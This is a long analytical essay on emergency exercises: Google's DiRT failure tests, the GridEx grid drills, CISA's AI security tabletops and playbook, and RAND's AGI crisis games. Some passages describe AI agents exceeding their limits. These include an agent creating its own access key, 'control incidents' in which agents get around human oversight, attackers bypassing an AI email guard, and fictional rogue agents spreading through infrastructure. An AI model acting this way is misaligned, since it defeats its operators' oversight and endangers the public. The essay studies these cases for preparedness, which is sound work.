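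In a second analysis, Borchers and colleagues trained a statistical model on the text of the emails and the logs of what each team did. Given one completed task and one missed task, the model would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time. An instructor could use such a model to spot a team in difficulty. But the researchers measured success only inside the exercise. They did not test learning before and after it or follow up in real incidents. Their results can help organisers run a better exercise, but do not show that the exercise prepares anyone for an attack.

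To learn whether exercises improve real responses, researchers need to compare how organisations that exercised and similar ones that did not handle a later emergency. Crimson Contagion came close to allowing this comparison, because 12 states took part and 38 did not. But the participants included New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut, which had some of the highest death rates in spring 2020. The virus reached their crowded cities early, so a simple count of deaths would make the exercise look harmful. The participating states had also volunteered or been chosen for reasons that may have affected how well they coped.

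A fairer comparison would cover the steps practised in the exercise, such as how many days after its first case each state requested supplies and whether it sent the request to the right office. Better performance on those steps would still not prove that the exercise saved lives, particularly if the federal warehouse was empty when the request arrived.

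## Google's disaster tests: causing real failures on purpose

A computing company can test its emergency procedures by switching off one of its own data centres, whereas pandemic planners cannot infect a city to test its hospitals. In 2006 Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, to cause such failures deliberately. It began with role-playing exercises, according to the O'Reilly book chapter *Google DiRT*. By 2012, when Kripa Krishnan, the manager who ran the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected*, DiRT was an annual event that lasted several days and involved hundreds of staff. They broke live systems. They also barred key experts and leaders from helping, to see whether anyone else could do the work.

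### How a test gets approved and stopped

A team can write a test for its own service, and a central technical team then judges the test's quality and likely impact. The technical team designs the largest tests itself, such as the loss of a whole data centre. Specialists from several fields review each test, which must include a plan for undoing it. Engineers can first try a new test in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, but Krishnan warns that a sandbox may have different settings from the live system.

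The owners of a service can exempt it from a test if they already know it would fail, and Google then counts it as having failed. Expecting a service to pass is not grounds for an exemption. Exemptions avoid outages that would teach nobody anything, but a team could also use them to put off a repair year after year.

*Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), one attendee's notes from a workshop on DiRT, lists the rules for participants. They must treat a simulated emergency like a real one, but a real emergency takes priority. They must label their messages clearly, unlike Hawaii's recorded missile warning. They must also avoid affecting users outside the company, though Krishnan admits that DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

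During the event, coordinators keep the tests from interfering with one another, and experts in a command centre monitor all of them. If a test goes wrong, the experts undo it or fix the fault. Krishnan gives no threshold for aborting a test, so the decision rests on their judgement. A trigger set in advance, such as a certain share of outside users seeing errors, would be harder to dispute during a test. Having the experts on hand makes the tests safer, but it also brings help sooner than on an ordinary night.

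Afterwards the participants write up what happened and file a report on each fault. A fictionalised account printed with Krishnan's article shows what a live test adds to a discussion. A test supervisor asks the on-call engineer how to restore a database from its backup, and the engineer says the team has written instructions. That answer would probably pass in a tabletop exercise. The supervisor then asks the engineer to restore a copy, and the attempt reveals that one command in the instructions is out of date and that the database has outgrown its allotted space.

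According to the workshop notes, a DiRT test succeeds when it finds a weakness that somebody can fix before a disaster. At an American nuclear plant, by contrast, each failure in a scored drill lowers the plant's rating, so Google's teams have less reason than the plants to choose easy tests. But Google's own staff wrote the main accounts of DiRT and chose which failures to describe.

### The earthquake test

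In DiRT's first major outage, the planners took down the servers that manage Google's source code. They found several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no backup. While engineers fixed these problems, the planners moved on to an imaginary earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They shut down a real data centre in the area, which ran many of Google's internal systems, and disconnected the headquarters.

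The systems should have kept running from other sites, but several existed only in the lost data centre. Some teams tried to move their services onto their desk computers, which failed because the headquarters was offline too. The outage also disrupted the systems that check users' identities, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

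Notification also broke down. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the outage had affected, so alerts could keep going to people who were cut off. In a tabletop exercise, a manager could have said in good faith that another office would take over, and nobody in the room would have known that this depended on the affected system.

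The software for approving internal business decisions switched to its backup successfully, but it was useless because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could name replacements. Fukushima's off-site centre had a similar problem when nobody completed the delegation of the prime minister's powers.

The planners also tested the emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference line. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Then one caller put the line on hold, and everyone else had to listen to the hold music. Google had fixed several of the earthquake test's faults by the next test, but repairs need testing too, because people could not have found the 40-caller limit while only one person knew where to call.

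### A test that became an outage

Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter of its book on site reliability, describes a test that went wrong. Engineers wanted to find services with a hidden dependence on a test database, so they planned to block access to that one database out of a hundred. Reviewers had examined the plan thoroughly and thought its limits were sound.

Within minutes, people inside and outside Google could not reach key systems. The engineers assumed the test was responsible and aborted it at once, but their attempt to undo the change failed. They then restored access to the backup copies of the database using a method they had already tested, and asked developers to fix a flaw in the software that connected services to the database. Everything was working again within an hour.

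The affected teams escalated the problem immediately, but the engineers did not follow the company's incident procedure, which was only a few weeks old and not yet widely known. Following it would have ensured that every service and customer heard about the outage. Google corrected the software and began to retest it periodically. It also now requires engineers to test the rollback procedure before they run a large test. This requirement matters most for anyone who writes abort rules, because deciding early to stop a test achieves little if the rollback fails.

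About a year later, a fault in Google's automation sent machines at small sites around the world to have their disks wiped. This time the responders quickly followed the incident procedure. They moved all the traffic to other sites within an hour and restored most of the capacity within three days. Google credits its incident programme and training for the response. This is better evidence than the pandemic exercises, because the same company neglected a procedure in a test and then used it in a later emergency. However, the test had turned into a real outage, and staff had had a year to get used to the procedure, so the improvement may owe little to deliberate testing.

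### Emergency access and diesel

In another real outage, many of Google's tools for troubleshooting and communication ran behind the systems that were crashing. Engineers' backup ways in worked, but they needed to know them better and test them more often. *Disaster Planning*, by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, describes a DiRT test of this kind of access, in which engineers practised using emergency credentials that bypass the usual controls while the normal access-control services were down. An intruder would value those credentials too, so the test also checked whether their use would be detected. The organisers brought in the team that watches for suspicious activity, and it confirmed that the right alert had gone off and that the request was legitimate.

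Recovery can also depend on ordinary supplies. In one DiRT test, a data centre had to run on its generators through a long simulated power cut, and its staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel while the usual approvers at headquarters were unavailable. The planners expected them to use the emergency spending procedure. Nobody at the site knew where to find it, so they found an employee willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

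Years later, Google's staff learned that they had also misjudged how fast fuel could reach the tanks. Peter Pellerzi, an engineer on its data centre construction team, tells the story in Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. Maintenance work had run down a site's fuel, so staff refilled the tanks as if in an emergency. Their plans had covered how long a truckload would last but not how long it took to unload. A full truck holds about 7,200 gallons and can pump at most 300 a minute, so unloading takes at least 24 minutes. Getting through the security gate and connecting the hoses took more time. If those steps add 20 minutes (an invented figure), a site with one unloading point can receive about 32 trucks a day instead of 60.

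When all of Chile lost power in 2025, Google's data centres there kept running. Pellerzi said staff had no written plan for a countrywide blackout, but they joined a shared video call and could start refuelling right away because nobody knew how long the blackout would last. This suggests that practising the parts of a response can help in an unrehearsed scenario, although Pellerzi did not compare Google's sites with others. Pellerzi also mentioned planning the year's DiRT and "ISON" tests, using the second name for tests that actually switch equipment off.

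### GridEx: a simulated attack on the power grid

Google owns the systems that DiRT breaks and can order their repair, but a power grid has many owners. Every two years the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, runs an exercise called GridEx in which these owners respond together to a simulated attack by a hostile state. GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by a tabletop exercise for executives on the 20th. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). The 2023 exercise involved more than 15,000 people, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

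SecurityWeek (2025) attributes the growth partly to new ways of taking part. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reports that the number of participating electric cooperatives rose from 35 to 77 after the organisers designed options for small utilities. More utilities now get some practice, but the count doesn't measure how well they performed.

No customer loses electricity in GridEx. PJM (2025), which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, let its member companies choose between a simulator and a tabletop and asked them to write one to three injects. It scheduled the play from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on dates that members knew months ahead. GridEx can test whether organisations understand one another's roles, but this schedule makes it weak evidence about whether a utility could reach its staff at night.

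NERC published its findings in March 2026. In one scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants pointed out that government agencies gave differing guidance on which laws apply and which detection equipment utilities may use, Utility Dive reported. American aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one in flight. A NERC spokesperson said that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which is often too late. Staff could detect the attack, classify it and notify the right people, and still have no authority to stop it. A discussion is a good way to find this kind of gap, and a live test would add little until the law is clearer.

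NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones and to clarify what help they would provide. According to its summary, NERC also recommended that military installations and the electricity industry work out together the electricity needs of critical defence sites. It called for better communication in a large emergency between the coordinators who oversee the grid's reliability and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry.

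Communication has been a recurring problem. Utility Dive reported that participants in GridEx VI agreed that losing communications would essentially stop them from restoring the grid, and communications equipment itself needs electricity. The American Public Power Association listed recommendations from GridEx VII that included better data links between control centres and alternative technology for voice calls. The repetition suggests that discussing the problem every two years has not been enough, but it doesn't prove that utilities ignored earlier findings, because the faults are different and repairing some of them depends on telephone companies.

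### Which parts can run for real

Robinson and colleagues report that Google regularly cuts the power to entire data centre buildings to see whether users notice. It can do this because other buildings take over the work and technicians can switch the power back on. Most households have no second grid to take over, so a deliberate regional blackout would endanger people who rely on medical equipment and never agreed to take part, and operators might fail to restore the power. Nobody could stop a test that started a pandemic or released a large amount of radiation.

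Google cannot test every disaster live. Robinson and colleagues recommend tabletops where a live test is not feasible, and give an earthquake as the example. In 2019 Google held another Bay Area earthquake exercise. Its questions included who would come to work if their own families needed help, and how teams elsewhere would take control if the local teams could not hand it over. Organisers can test the second question live by barring the local teams from helping, but not the first, because they cannot make employees fear for their families.

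Even when a drill can't cause a real catastrophe, it can still run much of the escalation chain for real. The examples below are inferred from the cases so far.

| Link | A live test with limited risk | What still needs simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Plant a harmless imitation of the fault where the monitor should find it | Warning signs that nobody has thought of |
| Classify | Let on-call staff assess the planted fault without notice | Weeks of conflicting evidence |
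| Notify | Page people at night with the usual network switched off | Phone lines overloaded by the public |
| Decide | Declare the leader unreachable and see whether the deputy takes over | A choice that would harm people either way |
| Act | Use emergency access, or shut down one part that has a backup | Shutting down everything at once |
| Stand down | Restart that part and tell everyone who got the warning | Recovery with damaged equipment and exhausted staff |

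Google's Red Team, whose members imitate attackers, usually warns only senior leaders before a test, not the responders. Live tests show how long responders actually take, which can be compared with a target. Robinson and colleagues suggest limiting how long an engineer may struggle with a problem before escalating it, starting with a limit of 15 minutes. American nuclear plants also have 15 minutes to classify an emergency.

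But links that work separately may fail when used together or under a heavier load. Blocking one database in a hundred disrupted key systems across Google, and the conference line that worked for one caller could not hold 100. A utility that has tried its backup radio with one control room does not yet know whether the radio would work with thirty calling at once. Grid operators could test this by having every control room call at the same time, without cutting off anyone's electricity.

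## The first US government tabletop exercises on AI security incidents

US officials and AI companies first rehearsed an attack on an AI system together in June 2024. Unlike the utilities in GridEx, which rehearse procedures they already have, they had no shared procedure to follow. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the operators of essential services defend themselves against hackers, ran two tabletop exercises that year and used them to write one, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published in January 2025.

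### An attack on an email guard

The first exercise lasted four hours and took place at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA brought together more than 50 specialists through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its standing partnership with industry. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services sent people, as did the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and mentioned several foreign cyber defence agencies.

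CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at first, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, but it has since posted the scenario online. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a scenario in which hackers got around an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. The players worked through the incident in three modules, and some of the government players joined only for the third, once the incident had occurred.

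This scenario tests the first two steps of escalation. The agent is itself a detector, so when hackers get around it, harmful messages arrive without triggering an alert. Once somebody notices, the organisation has to decide whether it has an AI incident or an ordinary email attack that a filter missed. It also has to work out who should report the problem, since one company may have built the underlying model and another customised it.

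Holding back some of the government players was the best feature of the Reston exercise, because the companies then had to brief officials who had missed the beginning, as they would in a real attack. If every player had heard every scripted update, nobody would have had to explain the incident. The newcomers still had an easier time than real officials would, because they knew that an incident was coming and that the people who understood it were all in one building.

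The exercise was too short to examine any one company's procedures in depth, although CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists examining those procedures and finding weaknesses in response plans among its objectives. It lasted four hours and had 50 participants, which left less than five minutes per person. Most organisations can have had only a few people in the room, and nobody sent a real warning or shut down a real system.

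Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies do the same with the government. Finding the right person during an emergency is difficult, as Google's staff learned when they needed diesel.

Participants disagreed about how much of this was new. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. Lucas, who attended one of the two exercises, doubted this in the commentary *Thoughts*, seeing AI as a technique that many fields will adopt and expecting their existing incident processes to be robust enough to adapt. Organisers could gather some evidence by giving a team its ordinary incident plan and the AI scenario, then recording each point where the plan was incomplete or wrong. If the team needed only a few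 additions to get through, Lucas would be right, at least about that scenario.

### Testing the draft

The second exercise took place in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models, and simulated an incident in financial services. Scale AI reported that more than 90 experts from government, finance, technology and AI companies attended. By then CISA had a draft of the playbook, and the participants tried it out.

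Holding one exercise before drafting and another after is a good model for any organisation that has no procedure yet, because the two serve different purposes. In June there were no agreed right answers to judge the players against, but the discussion could show which questions a procedure had to settle, such as what the companies needed to tell officials who arrived late. In September the organisers could compare the players' actions with the draft. If a bank's security manager had been unable to tell from it whether a manipulated fraud detector was worth reporting, the drafters could have rewritten the passage before anyone depended on it.

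The choice of players also helped, because people new to a procedure are better at finding its unclear passages than the people who argued over the wording. CISA had planned to add companies that use AI to run essential services, and it tested the draft on them as well as on AI developers.

CISA also avoided one of the problems that followed Exercise Cygnus, whose 22 lessons had no deadlines. It announced in June that the exercise would feed into a single document, due by the end of the year. CISA finished it only a few weeks late, although that does not mean anyone will follow it. Any changes that CISA made after September went into the final version untested, and checking them would have required a third, smaller exercise.

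Outsiders cannot trace particular instructions in the playbook to problems that arose in the exercises, because CISA's page on the series offers only the first scenario, without the second or an after-action report. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the agency's announcement that about 150 specialists who took part in the exercises had shaped the playbook. Its broad contents do match what CISA set out to explore, which was how companies and the government should share information and work together.

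CISA has been more open about other exercises. Its *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a larger exercise about attacks on cloud computing, reports findings from observation, questionnaires and meetings afterwards. One was that organisations still had trouble connecting their technical and business responses. A similar report on the AI exercises could have left out company names and anything useful to an attacker.

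### What the playbook asks for

In the playbook, CISA asks companies that build, supply or use AI systems to report to it incidents and vulnerabilities affecting those systems, in enough detail for others to act on. CISA also intends the playbook to explain what the agency may do with these reports and to make operators of essential services more aware of the risks. A warning from one company could help others defend themselves before they face the same attack.

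Companies share information voluntarily, and the playbook covers actions that CISA "may take" in response. It has no triggers or deadlines like those that bind nuclear plants, so a company can wait three weeks to call CISA, or never call, without breaking any rule in the playbook.

A company may be more willing to report an uncertain early sign if reporting is voluntary and creates no legal obligation, and early signs are the most useful to everyone else. But Lucas argued that companies might see more risk than benefit in sharing, in which case a new reporting channel would not solve the problem. A group like the JCDC can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a company may be happy to tell the Department of Defense something it would rather not tell the Department of Justice. Lucas suggested much finer rules about who receives what, and about removing sensitive details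 first.

The Cyber Storm report supports part of this argument, finding that organisations might report attacks sooner if the federal government shared information more widely and quickly. This gives CISA a reason to explain clearly what it does with reports, as the playbook tries to do. Companies would have a stronger incentive to report if CISA promised a specific response, such as sending each company that reports an attack a list of similar cases within two days.

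A tabletop is a poor way to find out whether a company would report an incident. In the exercise, the company's representative has agreed to come, the victim is fictional, and admitting to a security failure has no consequences. In a real incident, a lawyer who has never seen the playbook may make the decision. Organisers could test this more realistically by inviting the lawyers and giving them an inject in which the report might reach a regulator or a rival. Reporting may eventually become mandatory for some operators of essential services. A federal rule requiring them to report cyber incidents was awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

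### AI systems that act on their own

The playbook and both exercises dealt with attacks on AI systems or through them. They did not cover an AI system doing something harmful without an attacker, as in the invented case at the start, where an agent made itself an access key overnight.

CISA has since helped to write separate advice on that problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by CISA, the National Security Agency and the federal standards agency, NIST, is for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent gets around its operator's limits or human oversight by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity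 incident, so the same event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative.

The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if an attacker tricked it with hidden instructions, so they do not treat such cases as control incidents. This distinction makes sense for later analysis but is hard to apply during an incident. An engineer who finds an unauthorised access key does not know whether the agent acted on its own or followed instructions in a malicious email. Finding out may take days of log analysis, and until then it is unclear which advice applies. A company could avoid this problem by using the same trigger and phone number for both cases and determining the cause later.

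The practices are voluntary too, and include notifying the government. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. This advice goes further than the 2024 exercises, because a drill would require somebody to send the report.

### Who would answer the call

CISA promised in January 2025 that the playbook would be a "living document" with regular updates. Almost two years later, there seems to be no public record of a revised edition, a third exercise or a real incident handled under it. This suggests that CISA has stopped running the exercises, since it announced the first two and would probably have announced another. It is weaker evidence about whether companies have used the playbook, because they may report incidents in confidence.

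In August, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been fired since President Trump took office in January 2025. They included the person most responsible for a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. CISA had not had a confirmed director since Easterly left with the Biden administration. Its acting director planned to hire 300 people, while the proposed budget for 2027 would cut nearly 900 more posts. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive.

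These figures are for the whole agency, and the team that ran the AI exercises may have fared better or worse. But the departures matter for what may have been the most practical result of the first exercise, knowing whom to call. Suppose that a third of the CISA staff who made contacts in 2024 have gone, and that a quarter of their counterparts at the companies have changed jobs (an invented figure). If the two are independent, the share of pairs in which both people are still there is

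$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

CISA still does some of this work. It co-wrote the October practices and, as Mascellino reported, expanded its incident reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods. That month it also adopted a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The review would be a good time to decide who maintains the playbook.

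It is less clear that CISA would lead the government's response. The White House set up an AI task force in autumn 2026 and left CISA out of its public discussions of the group. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could have trouble working with the operators of essential services without the agency. The government's AI Action Plan gives NIST the lead in adding AI to incident response standards, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). A company could follow the playbook correctly and find that officials elsewhere in government were making the decisions. Crimson Contagion exposed similar confusion between HHS and FEMA.

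Officials could check much of this without another conference. A company could send CISA a report at night, clearly marked as a test, and time how long someone who understands AI systems takes to reply. CISA could then try to reach the task force and the company's own incident lead. The drill would take a few people an hour or two and show whether the contacts from 2024 still work. A third tabletop could then focus on questions that need discussion, such as which agency takes charge when nobody yet knows whether an attacker is involved.

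## RAND's exercises with officials on AI crises

CISA's exercises dealt with attacks that specialists at companies and agencies would handle. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has run a much larger series set among a head of government's closest advisers, who decide what the country should do. The players had no agreed plan for the crises in the exercises, and RAND wanted to learn what such a plan would need.

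### Two hours and two turns

RAND calls its format "The Day After". In *The Day After 2*, the cybersecurity writer Sean Lawson (2026) traces the name to a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. RAND used the format in the early 1990s for exercises on the spread of nuclear weapons, with more than 200 players from government, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research groups. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) called that project "fundamentally exploratory". Its goal was to survey how people in Washington thought about the problem.

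*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version, which takes two hours and requires no preparation from its 10 to 16 players. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents one department's interests but does not have to imitate whoever holds the post. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up and recommend a course of action to the president.

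The second turn is set later, when the crisis has usually become worse. After a new briefing and another discussion, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions. In some runs, they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and identify the questions decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players thought somebody should write. Like most tabletops, the format mainly exercises the classify and decide steps of an escalation procedure.

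Each run is short and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The latest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 games about economic and social disruption.

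The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Smith and colleagues expect the effects of AGI to be so large, and their form so uncertain, that the US government will probably make most of its policy in response to crises, though it can still prepare for them. They think games suit this preparation because researchers do not yet know which factors matter most, and players' choices and arguments help reveal those factors.

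RAND cites Edward Parson's 1996 chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* for this argument. According to a 2007 blog summary, Parson thought games were most useful for prompting creative thinking, but mostly unsuitable as experiments because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. RAND's use of the games to look for unanswered questions fits this advice, though using them to show that a particular policy works would not.

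### A cyberattack with several suspects

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible.

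A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. Their preferred responses differed most in how they would treat China.

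| Suspect | Response the players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | China would ideally join |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Rapid cooperation |

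The players thought they could not combine these responses. A government can hardly ask Beijing to help search the world's networks for a rogue agent while rushing forces towards Taiwan. If it chooses the wrong response, it may also lose the chance to use the right one.

Some simple arithmetic shows why uncertainty about the attacker can stop an escalation at the decide link. Let $p$ be the probability that China is responsible. Compared with waiting for better evidence, suppose that mobilising now brings a benefit $B$ if China did it and a cost $C$ if it did not. Mobilising is worthwhile only if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

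$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a wrongful mobilisation does four times as much harm as a justified one does good (an invented ratio), the president should wait until the advisers are more than 80% sure. Players who disagree about $C$ will disagree about when to act, even if they interpret the intelligence the same way. Officials could discuss the required level of confidence in advance, though it would vary with the crisis, and few governments would want to announce it.

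However, players said that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and accept more disruption to prevent further attacks. A real committee would feel the pressure to respond aggressively most in the first days, when it knows least about the attacker.

Players in all four runs called for faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be right whoever was responsible. These were strengthening the cyberdefences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have penetrated, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

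"No-regret" is a little too strong, because although these actions do not depend on the attacker's identity, some depend on other uncertain facts. Isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean could needlessly cut off a hospital or a bank. Disabling robots would also be disruptive, though planning to do it would not. The list is still a good starting point for an escalation procedure, because officials could prepare everything on it before a crisis and begin the less disruptive steps while investigators were still working.

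Attribution unsurprisingly dominated the discussion, since RAND had withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the questions for the first turn. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative because it came from the players' own reasoning. The scenario was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because a definitive answer arrived after a week. The players had also accepted an invitation to an exercise on AGI, so they presumably suspected an AI from the start, a hint that a real committee would not have.

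RAND's earlier exercises had raised many of the same problems. In the first half of 1995, it ran a Day After exercise six times about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, reported that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was attacking. Their first recommendation was to decide who in the federal government was in charge. The same problem may turn up thirty years later because nobody fixed it, or because attribution is very hard. An exercise cannot show which explanation is right, even if it is repeated.

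### Switching off only the dangerous machines

In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines that the attackers might control. Shutting down everything would have stopped water, power and transport, so they asked for a way to switch off only the riskiest systems. They could not say which systems those were, and they doubted that the government could organise such a shutdown.

The players' questions showed how much preparation the order would need. The government would first need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use and where. For essential services, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The president could use such a list to identify water as a priority, but not to decide which pumping station to disconnect first.

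The government would then have to contact the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. A machine under an attacker's control might not respond to an instruction sent over the network, so some players wanted a physical switch built into each machine. Systems such as water pumps would also need manual backups. A switch that lets the government stop a million vehicles would also be useful to an attacker, and in the two runs that discussed how to introduce such switches, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

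Players also asked how a shutdown would affect the economy and daily life, and nobody could tell them. Without an estimate, a president cannot compare the harm from the attack with the harm from the response. The players' difficulties would remain even if it were clear whether the government could lawfully order a shutdown.

In 1995 the players broadly agreed that drastic steps such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that a shutdown would be possible in a crisis. The players in 2025 wanted a shutdown but doubted that the government could carry it out. The two groups faced different threats, so the later players did not necessarily reject the earlier view. But the objection that a shutdown would not work should be addressed before anyone spends heavily on shutdown switches, because agents that had already copied themselves elsewhere would survive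 the shutdown of the original machines.

By the second turn, many of the players' options had become desperate. They wanted to attack the agents but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks they needed to organise any response. Google's engineers similarly found during a test that their plan for redirecting alerts relied on a system the test had taken down.

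Players in two runs considered what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared this would destroy equipment the country needed to recover. They did not settle this, but agreed that the government needed a message ready. Many also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far, which supports Gruetzemacher's advice to rely on prevention where regaining control would be impossible. RAND covered preparation for loss of control in a separate 2025 report.

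### Three European cabinets and a missing trigger

RAND Europe later took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results.

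The scenario centred on FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

In the second turn, the government lost its most obvious means of control because criminals had copies of the model on their own computers. In the first turn, they had relied on FlowGPT, so the cabinet could press its developer to restrict access or block suspicious accounts. A procedure that consisted only of calling the developer would have worked then, but it would have failed in the second turn, when the cabinet had to protect the likely targets instead. Players' suggestions for doing so included simulated attacks on critical systems to find their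 weak points.

Before choosing an action, the officials had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or an unusually bad run of incidents for police and network engineers to handle. Shamir and colleagues found that, without clear triggers, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and they list agreed escalation thresholds among the priorities for preparation.

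The criminal use of FlowGPT is hard to classify because it may consist of many ordinary crimes. No single theft or blocked computer would justify a cabinet meeting, and the total can grow for weeks without any one day looking exceptional. By contrast, a nuclear plant's instruments show when a reading passes a fixed level. A trigger for AI-enabled attacks would have to be based on the total number of incidents across many victims, which some office would have to compile.

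One possible rule, with invented numbers, is that officials must call the crisis committee within four hours if cyberattacks disrupt five hospitals or utilities within a week. The Robot Insurgency players would have appreciated this kind of trigger because it depends on the damage, not the cause, so officials could apply it before anyone knew who was responsible or whether an AI model was involved.

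A fixed trigger would also help when a government has invested in the model. To act against FlowGPT, ministers would have to admit that their oversight had failed and harm a company they had promoted, so they would have a motive to call the attacks routine for another week. The American ban on grace periods at nuclear plants guards against the same temptation to delay.

One reasonable objection to triggers is that officials who meet a new kind of threat should discuss what it is, and a number chosen last year may not suit this year's models. A low trigger would call ministers to so many false alarms that they would start sending deputies, while a high one would give them an excuse to wait. Having several trigger levels would reduce the problem, as it does at nuclear plants. The lowest might only require officials to meet and request data, so a false alarm would do little harm. Officials would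 still discuss the threat, with the right people already present.

The exercises are modest evidence for national triggers. They showed that officials in three countries had no such trigger and lost time as a result. Shamir and colleagues don't estimate how much time was lost, and no group played the same scenario with a trigger for comparison. Fukushima strengthens the case, because the evacuation plan there had no triggers tied to the reactor's condition.

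Even a good trigger needs reliable information. The European officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and depended on its developer's voluntary, possibly biased account. Players faced a similar problem in six American runs of the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In that scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for help. The players had to judge whether these claims were true before they could decide how to respond. Companies have reason to exaggerate their models' abilities when they want support and to play them down when they fear restrictions.

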